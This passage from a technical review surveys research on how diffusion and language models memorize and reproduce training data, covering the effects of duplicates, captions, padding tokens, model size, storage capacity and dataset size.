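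A model can still produce a passage after every full copy of it has been removed from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found passages that a language model could complete word for word, removed them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed many of them. Some had near-duplicates that the removal had missed, and others shared only short stretches with the remaining data.

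They also showed that someone could do this on purpose, by building training data with no long stretch of a chosen text that still leads the model to complete it. For code, a project with many slightly different versions of one function could have a similar effect by accident. The versions might differ enough to survive deduplication but together contain every line of the original.

### Outliers or typical items

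Even thorough deduplication leaves one copy of every item, and studies disagree about which of these items a model is most likely to reproduce. The three unrepeated images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Imagen were outliers. Two of their tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that unusual images are more exposed. Membership inference succeeded for 95.6 percent of the most unusual images and 94.1 percent of the most typical ones, a small but statistically significant difference.

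In the other test, they planted images of random noise in the training set between 1 and 64 times each, then compared the model's error on these images with its error on noise images they had left out. Some planted images reached the highest possible score after only two repeats. Random noise is about as far from a normal photograph as an image can be, so this result fits the formula in which distance matters more than the number of copies.

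Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found the opposite. They trained diffusion models on artificial strings of 16 symbols, built by rules that replace each symbol with two others, four times over. At one of the four levels, they used some rules much more often than others, so strings made with the common rules were typical and those made with the rare rules were unusual. All 20,000 training strings were different, and the rules allowed over 6 billion, so a model could produce many strings it hadn't seen.

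The models first learned to generate new strings that followed the rules, and only later began to copy training strings. The researchers saved each model repeatedly during training, drew 100,000 strings from every saved version and noted when each training string first appeared. Typical strings appeared earlier than atypical ones, except when the common and rare rules were at the top level, where there was no clear difference.

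They found the same pattern in photographs by training a model on 10,000 celebrity faces. Each face had 40 labels, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", which they used to estimate how common its combination of features was. The model began copying faces with common combinations earlier than those with rare ones.

The models also copied parts of strings before they copied whole ones. To measure this, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues looked at halves of strings, eight symbols long. A model that follows the rules will produce some halves from the training data by chance, so they counted only the excess:

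copying of parts = (share found in training data − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

If chance would give 30 percent and the model's halves match the training data 65 percent of the time, the score is (0.65 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30), or 0.5. This score rose before the models copied any complete string, and it rose first for halves made with common rules. Common parts occur in many training strings even when no complete string is repeated, so the models may copy typical strings first because their parts are repeated. Deduplicating whole items does not remove this repetition.

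These findings may differ because the studies measured different things. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when an item first appeared in a model's outputs. The noise-image and membership tests start with the item itself, so they can detect a retained item that the model would almost never generate. Models might retain unusual items more easily but be more likely to generate typical ones.

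López Amado and colleagues measured both effects on the same pictures, which they added to CIFAR-10. The pictures came from four collections, ranging from ordinary photographs to coloured handwritten digits. The researchers trained two networks and added different pictures to each network's training data, so every picture had a comparison network that hadn't trained on it. The table gives the number of repeats at which each effect became detectable.

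| Added pictures, from typical to unusual | Copies among 100,000 outputs | Raised critical scale |
|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 photographs | 8 | 8 |
| Photographs of things not in CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8 |
| Photographed house numbers | 8 | 4 |
| Coloured handwritten digits | 8 | 1 |

The more unusual the pictures were, the fewer repeats the network needed to retain them, but they didn't appear in its output any sooner. Among added pictures that never appeared in the output, the critical scale flagged 88 percent of the coloured digits and 26 percent of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Contrast may explain some of this, since the researchers couldn't fully correct for the digits' stronger contrast. But it can't explain why the digits also had a much higher critical scale in the network trained on them than in the one that wasn't.

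These results support the first half of the explanation, that unusual images are easier to retain. They don't confirm that typical images are easier to retrieve, because all four collections needed about eight repeats. The test could have missed a modest difference, since it included no repeat counts between four and eight. The studies also define "unusual" differently. López Amado and colleagues used distance from other images, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used rare combinations of features. An image of a bald man wearing lipstick has a rare combination of features but could still be close to many other images in pixel terms.

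This explanation fits Imagen less easily, because Imagen did generate its three outliers. It probably did so because Carlini and colleagues prompted it with the images' own captions. A caption that belongs to one image can make the network generate a picture that it has retained but would almost never produce by chance.

Carlini and colleagues report no matching figure for typical images that occurred once in Imagen's training data, so the reproduction of three out of 500 unusual images doesn't show how much being unusual contributed. A direct test would train a captioned model on typical and unusual images, all unrepeated, then measure each image's critical scale and prompt the model with its caption, but nobody appears to have run one.

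## Training experiments on captions

Repeated photographs in training data often have repeated captions, so a model may copy a photograph because the image was repeated or because it kept appearing with the same words. Somepalli and colleagues saw signs of the second cause in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Among the roughly 50 groups of near-identical pictures they found, the model copied only from groups whose captions were also similar. To test the effect of captions directly, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 in separate runs on the same pictures, changing only the captions.

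### Specific and shared captions

They started with photographs from ten ImageNet categories and gave them four kinds of caption:

- Shared: every photograph has the caption "An image".
- Class: the caption names the category, as in "An image of" a church.
- Descriptive: BLIP, a program that writes captions, describes each photograph.
- Random: each photograph gets its own string of six random tokens.

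Somepalli and colleagues trained the denoiser and kept the text encoder frozen. They then generated 4,000 images from each model, using the kind of caption it was trained on, and measured copying the same way as in their repetition experiments.

All four fine-tuned models copied more than the original Stable Diffusion 2.1. The shared caption led to the least copying and the descriptive captions to the most. This broadly fits the formula for the ideal denoiser, which returns a single training image whenever the caption belongs only to that image. But the random captions led to less copying than the descriptive ones, even though each random caption also belonged to only one photograph. Somepalli and colleagues compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves an image, and conclude that such a caption works best when it also relates to the image's content.

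Training the text encoder along with the denoiser increased copying for every kind of caption, most of all for descriptive and random ones. A frozen encoder may give two random strings similar vectors, but a trainable encoder can learn to move them apart, which probably makes it easier for the denoiser to connect each string with its photograph.

Making captions vaguer would be a poor solution. The model with descriptive captions had an FID of 17.7, while the other three scored between 39.8 and 47.4 (lower is better). Some of that advantage may come from copying, since copies statistically resemble the training images.

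### Repeating an image without its caption

Somepalli and colleagues next repeated some images, either with the original caption each time or with one of 20 captions that BLIP had written for that image. Varied captions consistently led to less copying. As the number of repeats increased, copying rose in models trained with the same caption each time and fell in models trained with varied captions.

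One comparison used 10,000 web images, some of which were five times as likely as the rest to be sampled during training. The copying score was 0.663 when each repeated image kept the same caption and 0.576 when its captions varied. Without repeated images the score was 0.638, so repeating images with varied captions led to less copying than not repeating them. This may be partly because the length of training was fixed. Showing the repeated images more often meant showing the others less often, and the others were probably easier to memorize because each still had a single caption.

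The researchers then used the extra captions across the whole training set to try to reduce copying. Each time an image was used in training, the program picked one caption at random from the original and 20 generated by BLIP. The table compares this with other ways of altering captions.

| Change to captions during training | Copying score, no repeats | Copying score, image and caption repeated | FID, no repeats |
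|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.663 | 18.7 |
| Twenty extra captions per image | 0.420 | 0.470 | 16.6 |
| Noise added to the caption's vectors | 0.560 | 0.598 | 20.6 |
| Random words in place of the caption, 40% of the time | 0.565 | 0.580 | 16.0 |
| Occasional random word added or swapped in | 0.638 | 0.669 | 17.2 |
| Occasional word from the caption repeated | 0.614 | 0.644 | 16.7 |

Adding twenty extra captions reduced copying the most, by a wide margin. Its copying score of 0.420 means 5 percent of outputs had an SSCD score above 0.420, so fewer than 5 percent reached 0.5, the usual threshold for a copy. With the original captions, more than 5 percent reached that threshold. Occasionally changing single words had almost no effect, presumably because the rest of the caption still identified the image.

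Varied captions did little harm to image quality. FID improved from 18.7 to 16.6, and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 30.5 to 30.3. When the researchers repeated images much more often, varied captions made FID moderately worse.

Extra captions probably reduce copying by spreading the training on each image across more image-caption pairs. Each model trained for 100,000 steps with 16 images per step, so it used each of the 10,000 images about 160 times. A model with one caption per image therefore trained on each pair about 160 times, compared with about eight times for a model with 21 captions per image. An ideal denoiser would still copy the image under all 21 captions if no other image shared them, so the extra captions may delay memorization rather than prevent it.

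Some of the benefit of BLIP's captions could come from removing names and titles rather than from adding variety. BLIP generates captions from the image alone, so it would probably caption the Lotz portrait as a smiling woman, which fits thousands of other portraits. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

These results come from fine-tuning on 10,000 images, whereas pretraining uses billions. A typical web image doesn't come up 160 times in pretraining unless the collection contains many copies of it. Naseh, Roh and Houmansadr also object in *Memory Triggers* (2023) that the web images came from the collection Stable Diffusion was originally trained on, and that training on them again could increase copying. Somepalli and colleagues found that the model scored much lower on the same images before fine-tuning, so the copying appeared during fine-tuning, although the earlier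 exposure may have made it easier. The experiments show that captions can make a large difference, but the size of the effect in a model trained from scratch is unknown.

### Simple images

Somepalli and colleagues noticed that the models trained on web images copied more than those trained on ImageNet photographs, and suspected that the web collection contained more simple pictures. They measured an image's complexity by how varied its pixel values were and by the size of its JPEG file. In a model trained without repeats, outputs resembled their nearest training image more closely when that image was simple (correlations of −0.32 and −0.29 with the two complexity measures). The researchers suggest that developers could leave very simple images out of the training data.

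A correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in similarity. Some of the correlation may also come from the similarity measure, SSCD. When the same researchers tested real users' prompts, they found that SSCD gives false matches between pictures with simple textures. For example, a plain logo on white could score high against a training image that the model never memorized.

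### Labels that describe nothing

Labels can increase copying even when they don't describe the images. Gu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using numbered labels instead of text captions. The model learns a vector for each label during training and receives it along with the noisy image. Models trained with the ten correct labels ("dog", "ship" and so on) copied more than models trained without labels, and copying stayed at about the same level when the researchers assigned the ten labels at random.

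The rate of copying depended on the number of labels. In a training set of 5,000 images, about 10 percent of outputs were copies when all the images had the same label. With 1,000 randomly assigned labels, the rate rose above 90 percent. Each label then covered only five images on average, so the model was in effect learning from a thousand tiny training sets.

Gu and colleagues then gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images its own label. More than 65 percent of the model's outputs were copies, while a model trained for just as long without labels produced none. This is some of the clearest evidence that conditioning can cause copying without added duplicate images. But the researchers trained for up to 12,000 passes over the data and generated images from the training labels. An ordinary user prompt will rarely match a training caption so exactly.

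Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on photographs from the same ten ImageNet categories produced a smaller effect. With 400 photographs, 22 percent of outputs were copies when every caption was "a picture", and 47 percent were copies when the caption also named the category. With 2,000 photographs, both rates were below 0.25 percent. Naming the category can therefore double the rate of copying even when 40 photographs share each caption, at least in a very small training set.

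Gu and colleagues' results with random labels seem to conflict with Somepalli and colleagues' finding that random captions led to less copying than descriptive ones. The difference may arise because Gu and colleagues' models could learn a suitable vector for every label, while the random captions had to pass through a frozen text encoder. Copying with random captions rose sharply when that encoder was trained too, which supports this explanation. With a frozen encoder, descriptive captions may lead to more copying because the encoder already gives different descriptions vectors that are apart. Neither group tested the explanation directly by giving each image a fixed random vector and varying the distance between vectors.

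### Words that captions share

Captions that differ overall can still share a few distinctive words. Naseh and colleagues looked for this in captions that mention Van Gogh, using a 400-million-image part of Stable Diffusion's source data. They grouped about 70,000 of these images by visual similarity. The largest group had about 3,000 captions with "Van Gogh", and most of those also contained "starry" and "night".

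In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 500 images for each of several prompts that used words from "Van Gogh starry night". With that phrase as the prompt, 64.6 percent of the images passed a threshold for similarity to the training images. The rate was 18.6 percent for a prompt about starry-eyed robots painting Van Gogh masterpieces during a power outage at night, and 35.6 percent for "Under this starry night, my rubber wader plotted world domination", which doesn't name the painter.

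Whether a word in a prompt makes the model reproduce a picture seems to depend on which other images have that word in their captions. Van Gogh's work made up about 52 percent of the images whose captions contained both "almond" and "blossoming", and those words could produce something like his painting without his name. For "sunflowers" the share was 2 percent, and the prompt needed his name to produce a similar result. This pattern resembles the behavior of the ideal denoiser, which weights each training image by its probability given the caption.

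The percentages are weak evidence of copying, however. Naseh and colleagues compared images by their CLIP embeddings and set the similarity threshold by hand for each group, so a new picture in Van Gogh's style could meet it. Their other example concerns a general pattern rather than a particular photograph. American flags appeared in about 10 percent of the training images they checked that had "astronaut" in the caption, but in 63.4 percent of outputs for a prompt about a Chinese astronaut. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on images from Midjourney, which may have made flags more common in its outputs.

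Shared words could still limit what caption variation achieves. If all 21 captions of a portrait contain the same unusual name, the name may identify the portrait however much the other words change. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with this weakness, because every variant is the original caption with something added. The method uses an object detector to find objects in each training image and adds them to the caption, so "a kitchen" might become "a kitchen, with a chair in the bottom-left". CLIP scores how well each variant matches the image, and the training program picks better matches more often.

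Chen and colleagues report a copy rate of 2.6 for their model, compared with 3.2 for one from Somepalli and colleagues' project, 5.3 for an older text-to-image model and 7.4 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. But these models differ in more than their captions, and the researchers used their own copy detector. Their model also had the lowest CLIP score, 23.1, compared with 27.8 to 33.2 for the others, so it may copy less partly because it follows prompts less closely. Training the same model with and without the added phrases would have been a better test.

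### How a caption leads to a stored image

Somepalli and colleagues' experiments show that a caption can lead a model to reproduce a particular training image, but they do not identify which part of the caption the denoiser responds to. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, much of the effect seems to come from the padding tokens after the words.

The model's text encoder, which comes from CLIP, always outputs 77 vectors. For a caption of ten tokens, these are one vector for a start marker, ten for the caption, one for an end-of-text marker and 65 for padding. Each vector can draw only on the tokens before it, so the end-of-text vector is the first that can reflect the whole caption. It is also the only one that CLIP's training directly adjusts to match the image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the padding by repeating the end-of-text marker. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP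 Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) found that the padding vectors are therefore nearly identical to the end-of-text vector, so the denoiser receives dozens of near-copies of the same summary of the caption.

Short captions have the most padding, and the known memorized prompts are all short. Those that Webster and Hong and colleagues published for Stable Diffusion 1 have at most 38 tokens, so each has more than 30 padding vectors.

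To find out which of the text encoder's output vectors matter, Kim and No took 458 prompts that each reliably return a near-copy of one training image. They changed some of the vectors, generated the image again, and measured the new image's SSCD similarity to the model's unaltered output. Because the unaltered output was already a near-copy of the training image, a high score means the copy survived the change.

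| Change to the vectors | Similarity to the unaltered output |
|---|---|
| Only the words kept; end-of-text and padding set to zero | 0.04 |
| Words set to zero | 0.42 |
| End-of-text set to zero | 0.95 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 |
| Padding replaced with the end-of-text vector | 0.85 |
| Words and padding replaced with the end-of-text vector | 0.49 |
| Words and end-of-text replaced with the average padding vector | 0.50 |

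Removing the end-of-text vector made almost no difference, because the padding still contained the same information. Removing the padding prevented the copy, even though the words and the end-of-text vector remained. Removing the word vectors left an output that still resembled the original, but its similarity score of 0.42 was below the usual threshold for a copy, so the words contribute something.

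These tests are hard to interpret because Stable Diffusion never trained with most of its text input set to zero, and images made from the word vectors alone were badly degraded. A score of 0.04 could mean that the copy depends on the padding, or only that the denoiser can't work properly without it. Kim and No also swapped vectors between two prompts, which avoids setting any to zero. Swapping only the end-of-text vectors had no visible effect, but when they swapped the padding as well, the model drew the other prompt's picture.

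The finding is compatible with earlier work on "trigger" words. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that changing the one or two most influential words of a memorized prompt can stop the copying. Changing a word before the text encoder runs also changes every vector after it, including all the padding, whereas removing the word's own vector after encoding leaves its effect on the padding in place.

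### Changing the padding

Kim and No's fix pads the prompt with exclamation marks instead of end-of-text markers. On their 458 prompts, this lowered the similarity to 0.14. Also setting the one remaining end-of-text vector to zero lowered it to 0.08. The fix needs no retraining and adds almost no computing time. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the two changes together hardly affected how well images matched the prompt or how attractive an automatic scorer rated them.

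The fix worked less well on the standard set of 500 prompts, where the average similarity was 0.39. Kim and No point out that some of these prompts don't reliably produce copies. The set also contains many template copies, such as the carpet seller's room, which seem to depend less on the padding.

*Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this difference in the model's cross-attention weights, which determine how much each text vector affects each part of the image. The end-of-text and padding vectors received more weight in exact copies than in template copies. Captions of exact copies have little in common, so the summary of the whole caption in these vectors identifies the image. Captions of template copies share a few words, such as a product type, and Ren and colleagues suggest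 that the model memorizes the picture through those words. Naseh and colleagues' "starry night" prompts fit the same explanation.

*You Don't Need All That Attention* adds to the evidence that copying has more than one cause. When Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced exact copies, the end-of-text marker received unusually high attention weight, but several other tokens often received more. When Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced template copies, the marker's weight in the early denoising steps was lower than for ordinary prompts. A fix aimed only at this marker would therefore probably miss many template copies.

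The padding also carries information that the model needs. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, gradually reduced the padding's weight in Stable Diffusion 1.4 as part of a larger change to cross-attention. Copying fell, but the images also matched their prompts less closely.

### Models with other text encoders

The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 pads prompts with a neutral token. Kim and No argue that this accidental change, not deduplication, is the main reason version 2.1 makes almost no exact copies. They didn't retrain either version to check.

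In the Stable Diffusion 3 developers' deduplication test, suspected copies fell fivefold, which is evidence against such a strong claim. If both models in that test used the Stable Diffusion 2.1 text encoder, padding can't explain the drop. Deduplication and the new padding may both have reduced copying in version 2.1. Measuring each one's share would require training the same model with each kind of padding, on data with and without duplicates.

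Such a test would also show whether neutral padding prevents memorization or only blocks one of the ways it happens. Kim and No changed the padding in a model that had already been trained with repeated end-of-text markers. A model trained with neutral padding from the start would still receive one end-of-text vector that summarizes the caption, and it could learn to rely on that vector instead. Gu and colleagues' models could return a training image from a single label vector.

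Padding plays different roles in other models. In *Padding Tone* (2025), Toker, Galil and colleagues tested six models by replacing each prompt's padding vectors with ones from an empty prompt. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL produced nearly the same images, so they effectively ignored the padding. Two models whose developers had trained or adapted the text encoder for image generation stored part of the prompt's meaning in the padding. Somepalli and colleagues' models copied more when they also trained the text encoder. One reason could be that the padding then held more of the prompt's meaning, but nobody has tested this.

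In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the padding vectors contain little information about the prompt at first. But these models update the text vectors during denoising, and Toker and colleagues found that the models use the padding as extra working space. All of these tests used ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether padding helps newer models reproduce memorized images.

DeepFloyd IF uses the T5 text encoder rather than CLIP's. Joo and colleagues applied their changes to 48 prompts known to return templates from this model. The share of outputs matching a template fell from 39 to 20 percent, but the images followed their prompts less closely. The method also spreads attention more evenly across neighbouring tokens and doubles the weight of the prompt's words, so the result doesn't show how much of the copying depended on padding.

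## Comparisons of model size, data size and training time

A diffusion model can copy images that are neither repeated nor captioned if it trains on a small set for long enough. Gu and colleagues found no copies when they trained on the full CIFAR-10 set, but when they trained on only 1,000 of its images for 40,000 passes, more than 90 percent of the outputs were copies. After 4,000 passes, models trained on 2,000 or 5,000 images had started to copy, while those trained on 10,000 or 20,000 still copied almost nothing.

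In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between training time and data size. They trained denoisers without captions on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity faces, reduced to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 faces, measured FID, and counted copies using Gu and colleagues' rule.

### Good images first, copies later

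A network with 4 million weights began to produce good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces it trained on. FID then stayed level. Copying began later, and the delay grew with the training set:

start of copying ≈ 300 steps · number of training images

By this rule, copying starts after about 307,000 steps with 1,024 faces. In the experiment, the network trained on 1,024 faces made no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2 percent of its outputs were copies at 1.62 million. With 32,768 faces, the rule puts the start of copying at almost 10 million steps. With only 128, it is 38,000 steps, which is before the network can draw a good face. Copying starts just as the network learns to draw good faces when the training set has a little over 300 faces. With any larger set, there is a period in which the network makes good new faces without copying.

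The ideal denoiser helps explain the order. Suppose the images again have one pixel, with eleven training values spaced evenly from −1 to 1 and a little noise (σ = 0.05). The ideal denoiser returns 0.204 for a noisy value of 0.25, close to the training value 0.2, and 0.396 for 0.35, close to 0.4. On a graph, its estimates form a staircase with one step for each training image. If all values between −1 and 1 were equally common in the world, the best estimates would be 0.25 and 0.35, which lie on a straight line. A network needs to learn only this line to make new images, and it copies training images when it learns the steps.

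Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones. Here, the smooth part of the function is nearly the same whichever faces are in the training set, so the network learns it in about the same time for every set. The jagged part consists of steps that depend on the individual faces. Adding faces makes these steps smaller and more numerous, so the network takes longer to fit them.

Bonnaire and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a much simpler network, in which only the last layer learns and the training data are random numbers. Training then splits into components that the network learns at different speeds:

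remaining error = starting error · exp(−speed · time)

The components fall into two groups, according to how fast the network learns them. Learning the fast components improves the denoiser as much on new examples as on training examples, and the time this takes doesn't depend on the size of the training set. Learning the slow components lowers the error on training examples but raises it on new ones. When the network is large compared with the data, the time needed to learn the slow components grows in proportion to the number of training examples. With enough data, the network can't fit the individual examples however long it trains.

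The 300-step figure applies only to these face networks. The researchers trained them with a plain form of gradient descent, while most developers use a faster method called Adam. On artificial data with eight numbers per example, training with Adam went through the same two stages in far fewer steps.

### Why this fits with the effect of duplicates

Copying began after 300 training steps per face in the set. Most of the runs used 512 faces per step, so a network in those runs had trained on each face about 150,000 times by then, regardless of the size of the set. Each face comes up less often in a larger set, which might seem to explain the whole delay.

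To test this explanation, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 512 faces, using every face at every step. Copying still began at a time proportional to the number of faces. A network trained on 512 faces needed about four times as many passes over each face as one trained on 128 before it started to copy. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure does not determine when copying begins.

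That result is consistent with the experiments in which extra copies of an image made a model reproduce it, if what matters is the image's share of the training signal. Each training step follows the average error over the faces it uses, so each face supplies 1/512 of that average when a step uses 512 faces and 1/128 when it uses 128. Every face had an equal share in this test, whereas duplicates give one image a larger share than the others.

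If the rule also holds for single images, a model would start to reproduce an image with k copies among n training examples after about 300 · n / k steps. In a set of 10,000 images, that is 3 million steps for an image that occurs once and 375,000 for one that occurs eight times. This is an extrapolation, because Bonnaire and colleagues did not add duplicates to their training data.

### Larger image networks

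Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width of their network, which is the number of features it computes at each layer. Doubling the width roughly quadrupled the number of weights and halved both times. Their scaling rules give these approximate values for 1,024 faces:

| Weights | Good faces appear | Copying begins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 190,000 steps | 610,000 steps |
| 4 million | 94,000 steps | 310,000 steps |
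| 16 million | 47,000 steps | 150,000 steps |

Within this narrow range, size mostly changes how fast a network learns to draw good faces and then starts copying training images. After 200,000 steps the largest network would already be copying, while the smallest would only just have learned to draw faces, so a comparison at a fixed number of steps would make size look like the cause. If a developer stopped each network as soon as its faces were good, none of the three would copy.

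The researchers who extracted the Lotz photograph got a different result on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 25 to 130 million weights until they reached a similar FID, then ran a membership inference test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the images left out of training. The test correctly flagged 17.3 percent of the training images for the smallest network and 42.6 percent for the largest, though the rate didn't rise steadily in between. Larger networks therefore tended to leak more at about the same image quality. However, two networks with equal FID can still fit their training images unequally well, and recognizing a training image is much easier than extracting it.

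The number of weights alone is a poor predictor of how much an image model copies. For each network design, Gu and colleagues estimated the largest training set at which 90 percent of outputs would still be copies of training images. Widening the network from 128 to 320 channels raised this limit from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Adding layers raised it at first and then lowered it. Their deepest network had 138 million weights, but its limit was only between 1,000 and 2,000 images. When two standard designs were trained on the same 1,000 images, one produced over 90 percent copies and the other about 45 percent.

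The number of weights a developer adjusts in fine-tuning also affects copying. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 500 photographs whose captions named their category. When they adjusted the whole denoiser, 38.8 percent of outputs were copies. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A setting called rank controls the size of these matrices, and a higher rank makes them larger. Copies made up 2.1 percent of outputs at rank 1,024, 0.25 percent at rank 256 and none at rank 16. A small LoRA may copy less because it can store less, or because it fits the photographs more slowly.

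### Larger text and code models

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that copying in text models rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in weights added about the same amount of copying. Copying also rose with the logarithm of the number of duplicates and of the prompt length. The pattern was less regular when comparing models from different families.

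For code, the cleanest comparison is between the two sizes of OLMo 3, because both were trained on the same data. In the version with 7 billion weights, Meeus and colleagues found functional memorization in 0.7 to 2.8 percent of the functions they selected. The rate was 20 to 70 percent higher in the version with 32 billion weights, depending on the set of functions. Near-verbatim copying was also up to 50 percent less common in the smaller model.

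Some of this gap may come from differences in coding ability. A model has to write working code before it can reproduce a function's behaviour, and the larger OLMo 3 presumably does so more often. Meeus and colleagues suggest the same reason for the low rates in StarCoder and CrystalCoder, which write fewer working functions. Coding ability is a less convincing explanation for near-verbatim copies, because code can work without matching the original wording.

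Two models of almost equal size can differ far more than the two versions of OLMo 3 do. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the first Harry Potter novel and of *Sandman Slim* lay in passages that a model would complete word for word at least once in 100 tries.

| Model | Weights | Harry Potter | Sandman Slim |
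|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 1 | 65 billion | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 90.9% | 0.4% |

Llama 3.1 memorized much more of Harry Potter than Llama 1 did, and the 8 percent difference in their sizes can't explain the gap. General skill doesn't seem to explain it either, since Llama 3.1 was not much better at completing *Sandman Slim*. The newer model's training data and its number of passes over the novel are more likely causes, but outsiders can't check either. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues found that the books they could extract most fully from Llama 3 models tended to be popular ones, which the training data probably contains or quotes many times.

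None of these studies settles whether a larger model reproduces more training items than a smaller one that fits the data equally well. A direct test would stop training the large model when its error on ordinary training items matched the small model's, then compare how many items each reproduces. The face-network experiments come closest to this test and suggest that much of the effect of size comes from larger models fitting the data faster, though the CIFAR-10 results suggest that size also has some effect beyond that.

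### How much a model can store

Size does set a ceiling on the total. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated it by training small language models on random tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The researchers measured how much the trained model shortens a description of its data:

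bits memorized = bits needed without the model − bits needed with it

Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely options, so it takes 11 bits to encode. If the trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, encoding it with the model takes only 1 bit, and the model has memorized the other 10. A 64-token sequence contains 704 bits.

As the researchers added sequences, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights memorized about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 full sequences. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each weight raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. The estimate depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for another family of small models that memorized random labels.

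Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per token of training text. If a typical token needs 3 bits beyond what general knowledge of the language can predict, the model would have room for 9.6 billion tokens, or 0.06 percent of its training text.

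A novel of 100,000 tokens would take up 300,000 bits, so the same space could hold 96,000 novels, or 21,000 at 0.8 bits per weight. In practice it could hold fewer, because a model also needs its weights for general patterns. This limit prevents a model from memorizing most of a large corpus, but not from memorizing a particular book that the training data repeats.

Nobody appears to have made the same measurement for a large image model. As a rough guide, the denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 860 million weights. At 3.6 bits each, they would hold 3.1 billion bits, or about 19 bits for each of the 160 million training images. A small compressed photograph of 20 kilobytes takes 160,000 bits, so the weights would have room for about 19,000 such photographs, far more than the 107 near-copies that researchers extracted.

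Gu and colleagues' work on image size gives some support to the idea that capacity limits the total amount of data a network can copy. When they shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16, the largest set that a network copied almost completely grew from about 1,000 images to just over 4,000. Both sets contain about a million pixels. The pattern did not hold at 8 by 8 pixels, where the limit was about 8,000 images, which contain half as many pixels in total.

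Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With very small training sets, models completed every training passage from a 32-token prompt. With the largest sets, they completed training passages no more often than passages they had never trained on, so they could have completed them all just because the text was predictable. This result is an average for unrepeated text, so it doesn't rule out rare exceptions or apply to a licence or novel that occurs thousands of times.

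In these text experiments, Morris and colleagues compared models trained on sets of different sizes. The models started to predict unseen text better only once the training set exceeded their capacity. This doesn't conflict with the face experiments, where general learning came first, because Bonnaire and colleagues followed the same network over time.

### Adding other data

A larger training set should therefore leave the model less capacity for each item, and a test on planted text supports this. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They added book passages, invented biographies and test questions, randomly assigning each item to occur 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before training, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted items so that the counts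 were accurate. For comparison, they also trained models without the planted text.

With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-weight model memorized less on nearly every test when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Matching the frequency of 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would require 80 copies in 500 billion. The larger models memorized more than the smaller ones at every number of copies and needed fewer copies before memorization became measurable.

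How much memorization is found depends on how it is measured. In the large model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower the model's error on it, but verbatim copying became detectable only at 16 copies. With 16 copies of a biography and most of its details in the prompt, the model could identify the missing detail almost every time. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the person's name.

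Both training runs included each planted item equally often, so the extra web text must have weakened memorization. The most likely reason is that training on other text partly overwrites an item before it appears again. Wei and colleagues tested this with 1-billion-weight models that received the planted text only during part of training. The model that received all the copies in the first quarter showed no memorization of them by the end of training, while the one that received them all in the last quarter memorized more than a model that received them throughout.

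This has a parallel in Stable Diffusion, whose final training concentrated on a smaller set of images, but no one appears to have run the timing experiment on an image model. A model may also retain passages it seems to have forgotten. After Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder2, it stopped completing many old passages, but longer prompts recovered some of them. Wei and colleagues likewise describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized.

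Adding data helps only if it doesn't bring more copies of the same items. Wei and colleagues kept the number of planted copies fixed while the corpus grew fivefold, but a developer who collects five times as many web pages will probably also collect about five times as many copies of a popular photograph or a standard licence, leaving their share of the data unchanged. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than Llama 1, yet it memorized much more of Harry Potter.

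### What developers can change, and what it costs

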